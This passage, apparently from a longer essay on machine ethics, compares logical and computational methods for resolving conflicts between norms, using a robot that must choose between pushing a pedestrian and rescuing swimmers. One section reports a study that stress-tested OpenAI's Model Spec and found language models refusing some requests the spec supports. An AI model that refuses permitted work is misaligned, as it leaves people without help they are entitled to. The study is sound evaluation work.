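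The two theories could then recommend the same acts on the bridge and the same compensation afterwards, but they would differ about whether the owner should say "we wronged you, for good reason" or "we harmed you, but we did not wrong you". The first answer gives more weight to the injured person's complaint. But if an act can be both wrong and justified, the fact that it is wrong no longer settles whether the agent should do it.

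When the reasons are equally strong, the robot still has no reason to cross rather than wait. Agamemnon may have been in that position, since Bernard Williams thinks that perhaps neither of Agamemnon's options was better than the other.

It also matters whether the swimmer is owed a rescue. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* points out that failing to confer a benefit is not always wrong. If rescuing is only a benefit that the robot may provide, the robot can avoid wrongdoing by staying where it is. If the town has put the robot there as a lifeguard, the swimmer has a claim on it too, and it does wrong whether it stays or goes.

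## Ranking norms and obeying as many as possible

An agent that keeps conflicting norms still has to decide which of them to obey. Many logicians and engineers leave the norms as they are and add a method that selects, in each situation, a group of norms the agent can obey together, so that it never gets conflicting orders. If the method counts as part of the moral theory and always selects exactly one group, the theory passes Sayre-McCord's test of consistency. Whether the theory justifies the agent's choice depends on the reasons for selecting that group over another.

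### Maximal consistent sets

Suppose someone is standing on the bridge while Ada, Ben and Cleo are drowning beyond it, and the robot could pull all three out if it crossed. It has four norms:

- n₁: Do not push anyone into the water.
- n₂: Rescue Ada.
- n₃: Rescue Ben.
- n₄: Rescue Cleo.

Norm n₁ conflicts with each of the others, which are compatible with one another. A set of norms is maximal consistent if the agent can obey all of them together and adding any other norm would create a conflict. The two maximal consistent sets here are {n₁} and {n₂, n₃, n₄}. The set {n₂, n₃} is consistent but not maximal, because the robot could rescue Cleo as well.

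In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor reasoned from inconsistent information by dividing the premises into maximal consistent sets and drawing conclusions from each set separately. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre adapted the idea to norms in 2001. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003) explains that they wanted a logic of conditional norms that does not assume directives are true or false. They write a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that x is obligatory in circumstances a. Given the facts and a constraint, they look for the maximal sets of norms whose combined demands are consistent with the constraint. Each set yields a group of demands, and they call the collection of these groups the outfamily.

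On the bridge, the constraint is that the robot cannot reach anyone in the water without pushing. The outfamily then has two members, a demand not to push and a demand to carry out three rescues. The method also works after a breach, such as when the robot has already knocked someone in, and that fact becomes the constraint. The norm against pushing that person no longer applies because the robot can't obey it, but a norm to rescue whoever is drowning remains.

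Each set is consistent, so neither implies that everything is obligatory. A norm that isn't part of the conflict, such as "keep your lights on", belongs to both sets and stays in force.

### Support from every set or from some set

When there are several maximal sets, a cautious agent treats a norm as in force only if it belongs to all of them. None of the four norms on the bridge belongs to both sets. The robot still has a weaker duty, "do not push, or rescue all three", because this follows from both sets. The robot therefore may not push someone and then drive on with its package.

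A permissive agent accepts any norm that belongs to at least one maximal set. It can justify pushing by n₂ and waiting by n₁, so the robot's owner can defend whichever it does. This standard can also justify much worse acts. Suppose nobody is in the water and the package is due in one minute. "Deliver on time" and "do not push" now conflict, and each forms a maximal set by itself. The robot would then be justified in knocking someone into the water to avoid a late delivery.

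To settle whether the robot should cross, the designers need some grounds for preferring one maximal set to another.

### Four ways to choose a set

Suppose that n₂, n₃ and n₄ each have a weight of 2. The designers could compare the sets in four ways.

| Method | If n₁ weighs 7 | If n₁ weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Set inclusion | Tie | Tie |
| Counting norms | {n₂, n₃, n₄} | {n₂, n₃, n₄} |
| Summing weights | {n₁} | {n₂, n₃, n₄} |
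| Strict ranking with n₁ first | {n₁} | {n₁} |

Set inclusion ranks one set above another only if the first contains every norm in the second and at least one more. Neither of two different maximal sets contains the other, so this method always leaves them tied. Counting ranks three norms above one, however trivial the three are. Summing compares n₁ with a total of 6, but under a strict ranking the total doesn't matter, because nothing of lower rank can outweigh n₁.

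The weights are easier to judge when we translate them into what the robot would do. If n₁ weighs 7, the robot will push one person to save four people but not to save three. If it weighs 5, the robot will push one to save three but not two. Someone might well think that the duty not to push gives way when enough lives are at stake, yet have no reason to set the threshold at four rather than three. A strict ranking needs no threshold, but the robot would then let any number of people drown rather than push one.

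Counting and summing also depend on how the designers word the norms. They could replace n₂, n₃ and n₄ with one norm, "rescue everyone who is drowning", and give it a weight of 2. Counting would then produce a tie, and summing would favour n₁ at either weight, although the same people are in the same danger. The designers could correct this by giving the new norm a weight of 6 when three people are drowning. Their only reason for doing so would be that they think each life counts separately, which is a moral principle they have to defend. Obeying as many norms as possible has no moral significance, however impartial it sounds, until somebody explains why these norms are the right units to count.

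### Rules about where a norm came from

Designers often rank norms by facts about their origin or wording instead of weighing what is at stake. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists three common rules for software agents: prefer the most specific norm, the most recent one, or the one from the highest authority. In the paper's example, your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook, but has just asked you to help with the vegetables. The recent request should prevail because it is better evidence of what she wants now.

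That is a good reason when the agent's task is to follow one person's wishes. It doesn't apply in the bridge case, where the duty to rescue is no weaker for being older. If the same designers installed n₁ to n₄ on the same day, neither recency nor authority can rank them. Specificity is also a poor guide, because "Rescue Ada" is more specific than "do not push anyone" only in that it names a person.

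Ranking norms by specificity works best when the narrower norm is plainly an exception. The philosopher John Horty's example is a rule against eating with your fingers and another that requires you to eat asparagus with them. But Olson and colleagues show that some apparent conflicts which designers settle by specificity are not conflicts. For example, someone says that you must cook on Monday and that helping to cook on Monday morning is optional. You can do your duty by cooking alone in the evening, so neither statement has to override the other.

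### Sorting norms by colour

When an agent has many norms, finding a good consistent set can take a lot of computation. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, a master's dissertation posted online in 2025, proposes a shortcut. The method represents each norm as a point and joins two points with a line if their norms conflict. It then colours the points so that no two joined points share a colour, which means that all norms of the same colour are compatible. On the bridge, n₁ might be red and the three rescue norms blue.

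The program next scores the colours, using a method the designers choose, and adopts the norms of the highest-scoring one. If the designers count norms, blue wins three to one. If they rank norms, a colour gets a point each time one of its norms outranks a norm it conflicts with. Red then scores 3 and blue 0 whenever n₁ ranks above each rescue norm, by any margin. So if n₁ weighs 5 and the designers rank by weight, this method has the robot wait, whereas summing the weights would have it cross.

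A further step adds any leftover norm that conflicts with nothing in the chosen group, which makes the group a maximal consistent set. Joyce proves that the group can also defend itself in the sense used in argumentation theory, meaning that it attacks every norm that attacks one of its members. This guarantee is weak because the method treats all conflicts as mutual, so a norm that is attacked always attacks back. Both {n₁} and {n₂, n₃, n₄} can defend themselves, so the proof does not establish that the robot was right to choose either.

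In tests on randomly generated conflicts among 16 norms, Joyce found that the method kept more norms than dropping them at random. When it chose the most numerous colour, it kept about as many as an earlier method that searches for the largest conflict-free set. But it can miss that set. In one arrangement of six norms, using as few colours as possible yields groups of two, although three of the norms are compatible. The graph also cannot represent conflicts that arise only among three or more norms, because its lines connect pairs. If the robot had room for only two passengers, it could obey any two of the rescue norms but not all three, and the graph would show no conflict among them.

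The dissertation also describes curtailment, a way to keep every norm. The program limits a lower norm to the times when the agent cannot follow the higher one. If "take lunch from twelve to one" ranks above "work from nine to five", the agent can work from nine to twelve and from one to five. Curtailing the lunch norm instead would leave no time for lunch. If the rescue norms ranked higher on the bridge, the program would limit n₁ much as the amended rule r₁′ did, so n₁ would protect the person in the robot's way only when nobody was drowning.

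### A robot that pays to suspend its norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz combine choosing among conflicting norms with planning under uncertainty. In their general proposal, an agent considers its highest-priority norms first and chooses the consistent group with the greatest total weight. In their implementation, the weights also determine priority. They tested it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person who wanders about and makes messes.

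Each norm has a weight and a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic.

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Always keep the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Never get damaged | 200 |
| Never injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

The program turns every formula into an automaton, a simple device that reads the sequence of events and checks whether it satisfies the norm. At each time step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends one, the automaton skips that step, and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. A cost t steps in the future counts for 0.99ᵗ of its full value. The total cost of a course of action is therefore

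Σₜ 0.99ᵗ × (the weights of the norms suspended at step t).

The robot has a model of how likely each action is to lead to each result, and it looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost. As events unfold, it also recalculates which past suspensions would best account for what has happened.

Suspension matters even when there is only one norm. The robot cannot always keep the rooms clean, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. Without suspension, every plan would have zero chance of success, so the robot would have no reason to vacuum. With it, the robot cleans for as long as it can and stops occasionally to recharge.

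In another scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits. Meanwhile, it cleans the other room if there is a mess there.

When the hazard is broken glass, waiting no longer helps. The person has a 0.125 chance of changing rooms at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage, which carries a penalty of 200.

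In the last scenario, the person is on the phone and the robot can warn them about the glass. Interrupting the call and leaving the glass where it is has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96. The first term is for the likely interruption, and the second is for never having a clean room again. The total is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor.

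### What backs the numbers

This behaviour seems sensible, and the robot could give reasons for it that a person would recognise, such as that it interrupted the call because someone might have stepped on the glass. Few people would ask why an injury has a weight of 40,000, since hardly anyone doubts that avoiding injury matters more than leaving a phone call uninterrupted.

But the weights are much more precise than that. Ignoring discounting, one injury counts as much as 8,000 interruptions or 200 steps of damage to the robot. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that protecting the human is far more important than protecting the robot, which supports the order of the weights but not their ratios. Those ratios determine what the robot does when it must weigh several minor violations, or a slight risk, against one serious violation.

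The discount on future violations also needs a defence. An injury 100 steps from now counts for about 37 per cent as much as an injury today. If the discount factor were 0.998 per step instead of 0.99, the total penalty for leaving the room dirty forever would rise from 100 to 500, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself, even though no norm or weight had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

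The program takes the weights as given. Designers could survey the people who live with the robot, or learn priorities from decided cases. Until they do, the weights are safest to rely on where the order is obvious and the gap is wide. They provide the weakest justification for a choice when the totals are close, as with 7 against 6.

### Agents that leave their assigned task

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares several ways of ordering an agent's concerns. The agent is a simulated rescue vehicle with instructions to save one particular person, but it may come across others on the way. It also has a norm against entering hazard zones, such as areas of fire or flooding.

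The experiment used 1,000 random maps, each with five people in danger and five hazard zones. The vehicle could carry two people at a time and could not pick anyone up after 45 units of time. In one version, entering a hazard cell took five extra units of time. In the other, it took no extra time but still breached the norm. The table gives results for the second version.

| Agent | How it decides | Assigned person saved |
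|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Heads for the assigned person and ignores everything else | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Also diverts to people nearby when this raises its utility score | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Heads for the assigned person but avoids hazards | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Diverts to people nearby but avoids hazards | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Avoids hazards, and diverts only if it can still save the assigned person | 81.1% |

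The dutiful agent saved an average of 1.54 people per map, and the utilitarian-deontic agent saved 1.36. Neither entered a hazard zone. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making that utility and prohibitions together do not cover.

The results don't show that keeping commitments is better than maximising the good, because the utilitarian agents here score one diversion at a time. They assign 50 points to each person on board and 100 to each person delivered to safety, but when considering a diversion they don't work out whether the assigned person will still be alive when they arrive. A utilitarian agent that planned the whole trip could take this into account and might do as well as the dutiful one.

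The dutiful agent strictly ranks the hazard norm first, its assignment second and other rescues last. This ranking is not obviously right. Suppose the vehicle has been sent for John and passes Sheila, whom it could save only by letting John die. It leaves her and goes on to John, and the justification to her family would be that it had been assigned to him. This might be a good reason if other rescuers were relying on the vehicle to reach John, but the simulation has only one vehicle.

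The hazard norm's rank is harder to defend. When hazards cost no time, the amoral agent saved the assigned person on every map, while the deontic and dutiful agents failed on about 19 per cent of them. In that version, those people die because the agents obey a norm that prevents no harm the simulation records. Real rescue teams avoid fires because fires injure rescuers. If designers wrote that purpose into the agent, it could check whether breaking the norm would hurt anyone.

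### Justifying a breach by the value it serves

Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, argues that an ethical agent must be able to consider breaking its norms. Some designers enforce a norm by deleting the forbidden act from the list of things the agent can do. The agent then always obeys, even when the people who made the norm would have wanted an exception. Since nobody can foresee every such case, Bench-Capon would have agents choose acts based on the values or needs those acts promote.

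He gives an example based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent can work or play. An agent that works has surplus food in winter, while one that plays will starve unless a worker feeds it. The community could adopt two norms, one against playing in summer and another against feeding those who played, so that nobody gains by idleness. If two agents agree to take turns working, one this year and the other next, the agent that plays breaks a norm, and so does the worker that feeds it. But the agreement ensures that there is enough food, which was the purpose of the norms, and the worker is keeping a promise. Both agents can therefore justify breaking the norms.

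This kind of reasoning needs a ranking of values, and Bench-Capon thinks that preferences between values may be subjective. To find a less subjective basis, he turns to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food and shelter at the bottom, then safety, belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment. If lower needs come first, an agent is selfish when it puts a higher need of its own before someone else's lower need. The delivery robot's owner would be selfish in this sense if he let a swimmer drown to protect his reputation for punctuality. The swimmer's family could understand and dispute the reason for this ranking, whereas a weight of 7 comes with no such reason.

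The ranking doesn't settle the conflict between n₁ and the rescue norms, because both serve the same need, staying alive. If the person on the bridge would only get wet, the ranking would favour crossing. When her life is in danger too, the designers must again compare numbers and probabilities, or ask whether pushing someone is worse than failing to save someone.

Bench-Capon himself also departs from the hierarchy. He argues that the worker can be right to refuse food to a starving player who was merely idle, because norms collapse if nobody punishes those who break them. The hierarchy would seem to require the worker always to feed the player, since food is a more basic need than feasting with friends. Bench-Capon would allow some mercy for a first offence. The designers must decide how much, and they also choose the values and the rules in all the systems he describes.

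### Testing a published specification for conflicts

Some companies that develop large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, publish long documents on how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts within one of these documents, OpenAI's Model Spec. From a list of 3,307 values, they generated over 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for his board promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats.

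Twelve models from four companies, all available in 2025, answered the requests. The researchers scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. They then had three language models judge whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's own document, and used the majority verdict.

The judges found a problem with all five responses for 1.1 per cent of requests in a random sample of 1,000, and for 5.1 per cent in a sample where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7 per cent among requests with the least disagreement to 9.7 per cent among those with the most. The researchers reason that if five very different responses all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. One recurring conflict involves requests for information that could be dangerous but could also serve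 honest research, where refusing goes against the principle "assume best intentions" and helping goes against the principles on safety.

This is good evidence of conflict, but not proof. Five responses are only a sample, and a sixth might have given the researcher something useful and safe. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, on 68 to 77 per cent of responses. The models may sometimes simply have disobeyed. All five models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, which the judges counted as a breach of the instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a tension with the principles on factual accuracy. Such a test also cannot establish consistency in Sayre-McCord's sense, because the next request might reveal a conflict that did not appear in the first 300,000.

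The study also found the opposite problem, requests where the models behaved differently but the judges passed every response. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself. The document supported both kinds of response and gave the judges no grounds for preferring the more helpful one.

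Where the written principles leave a choice open, the models still show fairly stable priorities. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first and Google's Gemini tended to put emotional depth first, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. A user can infer these unwritten weights by comparing many responses, but the pattern itself doesn't justify putting efficiency before ethical responsibility.

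## Building the theory from decided cases

A designer who ranks or weights norms has to do so before the robot meets a hard case. Common-law judges instead decide disputes as they arise and give a reason for each decision, which later judges have to respect. An agent could build its moral theory in the same way, starting with a few decided cases and adding to them only when a new situation requires a decision. Its theory would then contain only rankings that were needed to decide a case, each with a stated reason.

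The philosopher John Horty has worked out this idea in the most detail. He provides a logic for drawing conclusions from conflicting reasons and a model of how past decisions rank those reasons.

### Reasons as default rules

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), Horty treats a reason as the premise of a default rule, which supports a conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it. For example, "someone is drowning" is a reason to cross a bridge because a default rule leads from that fact to crossing. A default theory consists of the facts, a set of default rules and an order of priority among the rules.

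To find out what the agent should do, we choose a set S of rules and ask whether a reasonable agent could act on exactly those. A rule is binding relative to S if it meets three conditions:

- It is triggered: the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S imply its premise.
- It is not conflicted: the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S do not imply the opposite of its conclusion.
- It is not defeated: no triggered rule with higher priority supports the opposite conclusion.

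Horty calls S a proper scenario if the rules that are binding relative to S are exactly the rules in S.

Suppose someone is on the bridge and someone else is drowning, so that both r₁ (do not cross) and r₂ (cross) are triggered, and r₂ ranks above r₁. Then {r₂} is a proper scenario, because r₁ conflicts with r₂ and nothing defeats r₂. {r₁} is not proper, because r₂ defeats r₁. {r₁, r₂} fails because the two rules' conclusions contradict each other, and the empty set fails because it leaves out r₂, which is binding. The robot should therefore cross. Without a ranking, {r₁} and {r₂} would both be proper scenarios, which is why Baum and colleagues' robot had to choose at random.

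The order of priority is fixed in this version. Horty also describes theories with variable priorities, in which some default rules have conclusions about how other rules rank. One such rule might put r₁ above r₂ whenever a lifeguard is on her way. This lets a theory include reasons for its rankings, as Sayre-McCord's condition of connectedness requires.

### What a decision adds

Horty's model of precedent takes the ranking from past decisions. It builds on HYPO and CATO, two earlier computer models of legal argument that describe a case by its factors, the relevant facts that each favour one side. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines a case as a triple (s, X, x), where s is the set of factors present, X is the judge's reason, and x is the outcome. The reason consists of some or all of the factors in s that favour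 x.

The decision shows that X outweighs everything on the other side. Let Y be any reason for the winning side and Y′ any reason for the losing side. The case ranks Y above Y′ if and only if

X ⊆ Y and Y′ ⊆ s.

Y includes everything the judge relied on, and Y′ includes only opposing factors that were present in the case and were outweighed. If the judge's reason was enough to decide the case, a reason that adds to it would also have been enough, and would still be enough against fewer opposing factors. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning.

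In an example from Liu and colleagues, the defendant obtained a trade secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. In the defendant's favour, the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders, and the information was available elsewhere. The court finds for the plaintiff because of the deception. If a later dispute has the same facts except that the plaintiff disclosed nothing, the court must again find for the plaintiff, since the defendant's side is now weaker.

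A case base is a collection of cases. It ranks one reason above another if at least one of its cases does, and it is inconsistent if it ranks each of two reasons above the other. Under Horty's rule, a new decision must not make a consistent case base inconsistent.

### Three cases on the bridge

Suppose two facts favour crossing: someone is drowning (d), and the swimmer has begun to go under (u). Two others favour waiting: someone is on the bridge (b), and a lifeguard is on her way (g). Judges have decided three cases.

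| Case | Facts | Decision | Reason given | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d, b | Cross | d | {d} above {b} |
| 2 | d, b, g | Wait | b and g | {b, g} above {d} |
| 3 | d, u, b, g | Cross | u | {u} above {b, g} |

The judge in case 2 can depart from case 1 because a lifeguard is coming and she includes this in her reason. If she had cited only the person on the bridge, she would have ranked {b} above {d}, and the base would have become inconsistent.

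In case 3, the earlier decisions allow the judge either act. She may wait because of b and g, or cross because of u, which nobody has weighed before. But she may not use d alone as her reason to cross, since that would put {d} above {b, g}, contrary to case 2.

A decision also settles more when its reason is broader. Suppose the judge in case 2 had cited only the lifeguard. The base would still be consistent, but {g} would rank above {d}, so the robot would have to leave a swimmer to the lifeguard even when the bridge was empty. She cited both facts, which leaves that question open. When a judge gives no reason, Horty's model can treat all the factors on the winning side as the reason, which commits later judges to as little as possible.

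### Why some decision is always open

In Horty's model, the past decisions of an agent that decides case by case never rule out every answer to a new case, as long as the base of those decisions is consistent.

Let P be the set of factors that favour crossing in the new situation, and Q the set of factors that favour waiting. A judge who wants to cross takes the least risk by citing every factor in P, since a reason that cites more factors yields fewer rankings.

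1. Suppose that crossing because of P would make the base inconsistent. The base must then already rank some part of Q (or all of it) above a reason that includes all of P. By a fortiori reasoning, it ranks Q above P.
2. Suppose that waiting because of Q would also make the base inconsistent. By the same argument, the base ranks P above Q.
3. If both were true, the base would already be inconsistent. So if the base is consistent, the judge may cross because of P or wait because of Q.

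(The argument assumes that the situation contains at least one factor and that nobody has decided a case for no reason at all.)

If the list of factors is finite, judges can therefore go on to decide every combination without reversing an earlier decision. The theory would then be complete for those factors and would never require the robot both to cross and to wait. This lends some support to Sayre-McCord's view that an agent may leave questions open, since the agent can answer them later without starting again.

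But the finished theory need not be connected or correct. {u} ranks above {b, g} only because a judge decided so, and the base would have been equally consistent if she had decided the reverse. If the judge in case 1 was mistaken, later judges have to repeat her mistake unless they can point to a new factor or have the power to overrule her.

### When the base is already inconsistent

Real judges sometimes contradict one another. Suppose a fourth judge faces the facts of case 1 and decides that the robot should wait because someone is on the bridge. The base now ranks both {d} above {b} and {b} above {d}. No further decision can make it consistent, so the original rule would forbid every decision.

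Horty's answer is to weaken the rule: a decision must add no new inconsistency. If two reasons each rank above the other after the decision, they must already have done so before it. The inconsistent base then gives these results:

- If someone is drowning and someone is on the bridge, the robot may cross or wait.
- If the swimmer has also begun to go under, it must cross. Case 1 puts {d, u} above {b}, and no case puts {b} above {d, u}.
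- If the swimmer is not yet going under but a lifeguard is on her way, it must wait, because case 2 puts {b, g} above {d} and no case does the reverse.

In *Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents*, Ilaria Canavotto shows that under this rule, consistent obligations can follow from an inconsistent case base. A small change to the earlier argument explains why. Crossing because of P adds an inconsistency only if the base ranks Q above P and does not rank P above Q. Waiting because of Q adds one only if the base ranks P above Q and does not rank Q above P. These two conditions cannot both hold, so the agent can always do at least one of the two acts without adding an inconsistency.

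This defines precisely what it means to be as consistent as possible while still having a reason for each choice. The agent keeps every past decision and its reason, and no new decision adds to the contradictions. The conflict between cases 1 and 4 leaves the robot free to choose when it meets exactly those facts again, whereas in the logic that led to normative explosion, one conflict made every act obligatory.

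In that situation, though, the robot's owner can again defend whichever act the robot performs by citing case 1 or case 4. The rule also doesn't repair the case base, since it gives a careless decision the same weight as a careful one until somebody overrules one of them.

Other methods of reasoning from cases can go wrong when precedents conflict. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, describe a method that starts with a presumption of innocence and treats past cases as arguments that attack the presumption or one another. Suppose one past defendant was found guilty of homicide and another, on the same recorded facts, was not. The two cases attack each other, so the method accepts neither. It doesn't accept the presumption of innocence either, so it finds the next defendant with those facts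 guilty. This conviction results only from the contradiction, since no accepted case supports it. Paulino-Passos and Toni show that a revised method, which in effect uses only some of the past cases, avoids this problem.

### Inducing a principle from experts' verdicts

A set of decided cases often doesn't settle a new one. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two early researchers in machine ethics, wanted a program that could infer a general principle from experts' verdicts.

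In one of the Andersons' examples, a patient refuses to take a medicine on time. The medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable, and skipping it does no harm. The program must decide whether to notify an overseer. It scores each option on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim reconstruct the scores as (0, 1, −2) for notifying and (0, −1, 2) for not notifying. The Andersons take the correct answer, not to notify, from the work of two biomedical ethicists.

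After processing a range of such cases, the program looks for a principle that fits all the verdicts. The principle it found is that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and would either cause any harm or sacrifice a serious benefit. This principle goes beyond what Horty's model would infer, because it also covers cases that no earlier verdict settles a fortiori. Inferring such a principle is also riskier, since several principles may fit the same verdicts but imply different ones for the next patient.

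Hooker and Kim object that moral intuitions are less consistent than this method requires. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details influenced people's judgements. The Andersons could answer that they rely on ethicists, who have thought longer about such matters. Hooker and Kim reply that ethicists' intuitions are not significantly different from other people's, but they admit in a footnote that their evidence for this is indirect. The research they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions about cases.

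If two ethicists disagree even once, giving opposite verdicts on options with the same scores, no principle based only on the scores can fit both verdicts. The Andersons would not let a machine decide when experts disagree. Hooker and Kim point out that a machine may have to, because not choosing is itself a choice.

Their objection to the scores is less persuasive. They imagine a company that could benefit ten thousand people by giving false testimony that sends a manager to prison. To forbid this, they argue, the program would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. This assumes that the program adds up the scores, but the principle it found does not add them up. That principle gives no ground for challenging a fully autonomous decision, however large the benefit.

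### Teaching the bridge robot

In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), Canavotto and Horty propose having machines acquire norms as the common law does, through many people's decisions about particular cases. One of their examples is a robot childminder. Baum and colleagues drew on this proposal for the bridge robot. Dargasz built a working version and tested it in simulation.

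When its "moral judge" corrects it, the robot adds the rule it has been taught, if that rule is new, and ranks it above every rule it has just acted on. If the robot waited at the bridge and learns that it should have rescued the swimmer because she was drowning, it will from then on rank r₂, the rule for rescuing her, above r₁, the rule it followed when it waited.

The robot separately learns from rewards how to carry out its duties. It has one neural network for reaching swimmers, another for delivering packages, and a third that predicts which moves would push somebody into the water.

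In the main experiment, the judge was a program that put rescuing first. After 100 episodes of feedback, the robot had learned both rules and their order. Dargasz then ran 1,000 test episodes. The robot delivered its package in all of them and rescued someone in all 631 in which somebody was in the water. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, exactly those in which it detected a conflict between its duties.

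Dargasz compared it with an agent trained by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which combined rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. This agent also made every delivery. It performed a rescue in all 874 episodes in which somebody was in the water and never pushed anyone. It had learned that the swimmer would survive if it waited for the person on the bridge to move on. It had also learned where a pedestrian always fell in, and went there in advance.

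Dargasz argues that the reward-trained agent had adapted too closely to one simulation. That is plausible for its habit of waiting where the pedestrian fell in, which would be useless if people fell in elsewhere, but less convincing for how it handled the conflict. A robot that can save the swimmer without pushing anyone should do so, and the reason-based robot pushed 44 people because its rules did not include a check for whether it had time to wait.

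This weakness is clearer in a test that started every episode with the conflict already under way and gave each collision a 50 per cent chance of pushing the person into the water. When swimmers had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the robot completed its rescue in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone into the water in 456. When the chance of drowning was 30 per cent, it completed its rescue in 413 and pushed someone into the water in 450. It still crossed every time, because its rules don't take probabilities into account. Dargasz recognises this as a limitation. The robot was not compared with the reward-trained agent in this test because the method used to set that agent's rewards applies only to simulations without chance events.

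Learning the right rules also did not guarantee that the robot could follow them. Dargasz trained one robot with a person always standing on the left of two bridges, then moved the person to the right bridge. The robot pushed someone into the water 438 times in 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict between duties. Its network for predicting pushes had never learned to treat the right bridge as dangerous. In another simulation, the robot pushed one person into the water on its way to a swimmer, then rescued that person before going on to the swimmer.

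### When the judges disagree

Baum and colleagues expect that human judges may give inconsistent feedback, and they leave the problem to future research. The judge in Dargasz's main experiment was a program that followed one fixed theory, so the experiment did not test what happens when judges disagree. But we can work out what would happen by using the published algorithm.

Suppose one judge has taught the robot to rank r₂ above r₁. The robot rescues a swimmer, and another judge tells it that it should have waited because someone was on the bridge. The robot adds a ranking of r₁ above r₂ but keeps the earlier one, since the algorithm has no step for removing it. Each rule now defeats the other. By Horty's definition, the only proper scenario is then the empty set, so the robot has no duties in this situation. It goes back to delivering its package without any moral restriction, which may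 mean driving over the bridge, pushing the person in and ignoring the swimmer, an outcome neither judge wanted.

More feedback about the same two rules would not help. The robot ranks the rule it is taught above only those rules it has just acted on, and it has acted on none, so the order would not change.

The same thing can happen when the judges agree. Cases 1 and 2 are consistent in Horty's model because the judge in case 2 relied on the person on the bridge and the lifeguard together. But each of the robot's rules has only one fact as its premise. If the judge in case 2 cites only the person on the bridge, r₁ and r₂ defeat each other again. If she cites only the lifeguard, the robot will leave swimmers to the lifeguard even when the bridge is empty. Designers could avoid this by letting a rule's premise include several facts. They could handle real disagreement between judges with Horty's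 weaker rule for inconsistent bases, which would allow the robot to cross or wait when the precedents conflict, but not to ignore both people.

### The particularist objection

Moral particularists doubt that decisions about one case can settle another in this way. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue.

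This is a problem for Horty's model of precedent because each factor always favours the same side. Suppose a dog is in rough water, someone is on the bridge, and a lifeguard is about to risk her life by jumping in after the dog. A judge tells the robot to cross and fetch the dog so that the lifeguard does not have to. But the base already lists "a lifeguard is on her way" as a factor in favour of waiting, so the model records that the dog and the rough water outweighed the person on the bridge and the lifeguard.

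The next day the facts are the same except that there is no lifeguard. By a fortiori reasoning, the robot now has one less reason to wait, so it must cross and push a person into rough water for the sake of a dog. But the danger to the lifeguard was what justified crossing the day before.

Designers can correct this by adding a factor, "a lifeguard is about to jump into rough water", which favours crossing. A particularist will answer that some further fact could reverse that factor too, and that nobody can list all such facts in advance. On this view, seeing how the facts of a case bear on one another takes good judgement, which a list of factors can't replace.

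Horty accepts that the force of a reason depends on its context but denies that this makes principles useless, because default rules allow for exceptions. In the drug example, a stronger rule about people who have taken the drug defeats the ordinary rule, "If it looks red, it is red." The ordinary rule can still be a good one even though it sometimes fails.

This reply is convincing about default rules in general, but less so about the model of precedent, which needs factors with a fixed direction to apply a decision to new cases. If every new fact could reverse any factor, an earlier decision would bind a later judge only when the facts were exactly the same. The model works best where such reversals are rare and a judge can add a factor when she notices a reversal, though the robot may already have pushed someone in by then.

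## Whether fitting principles to judgements justifies them

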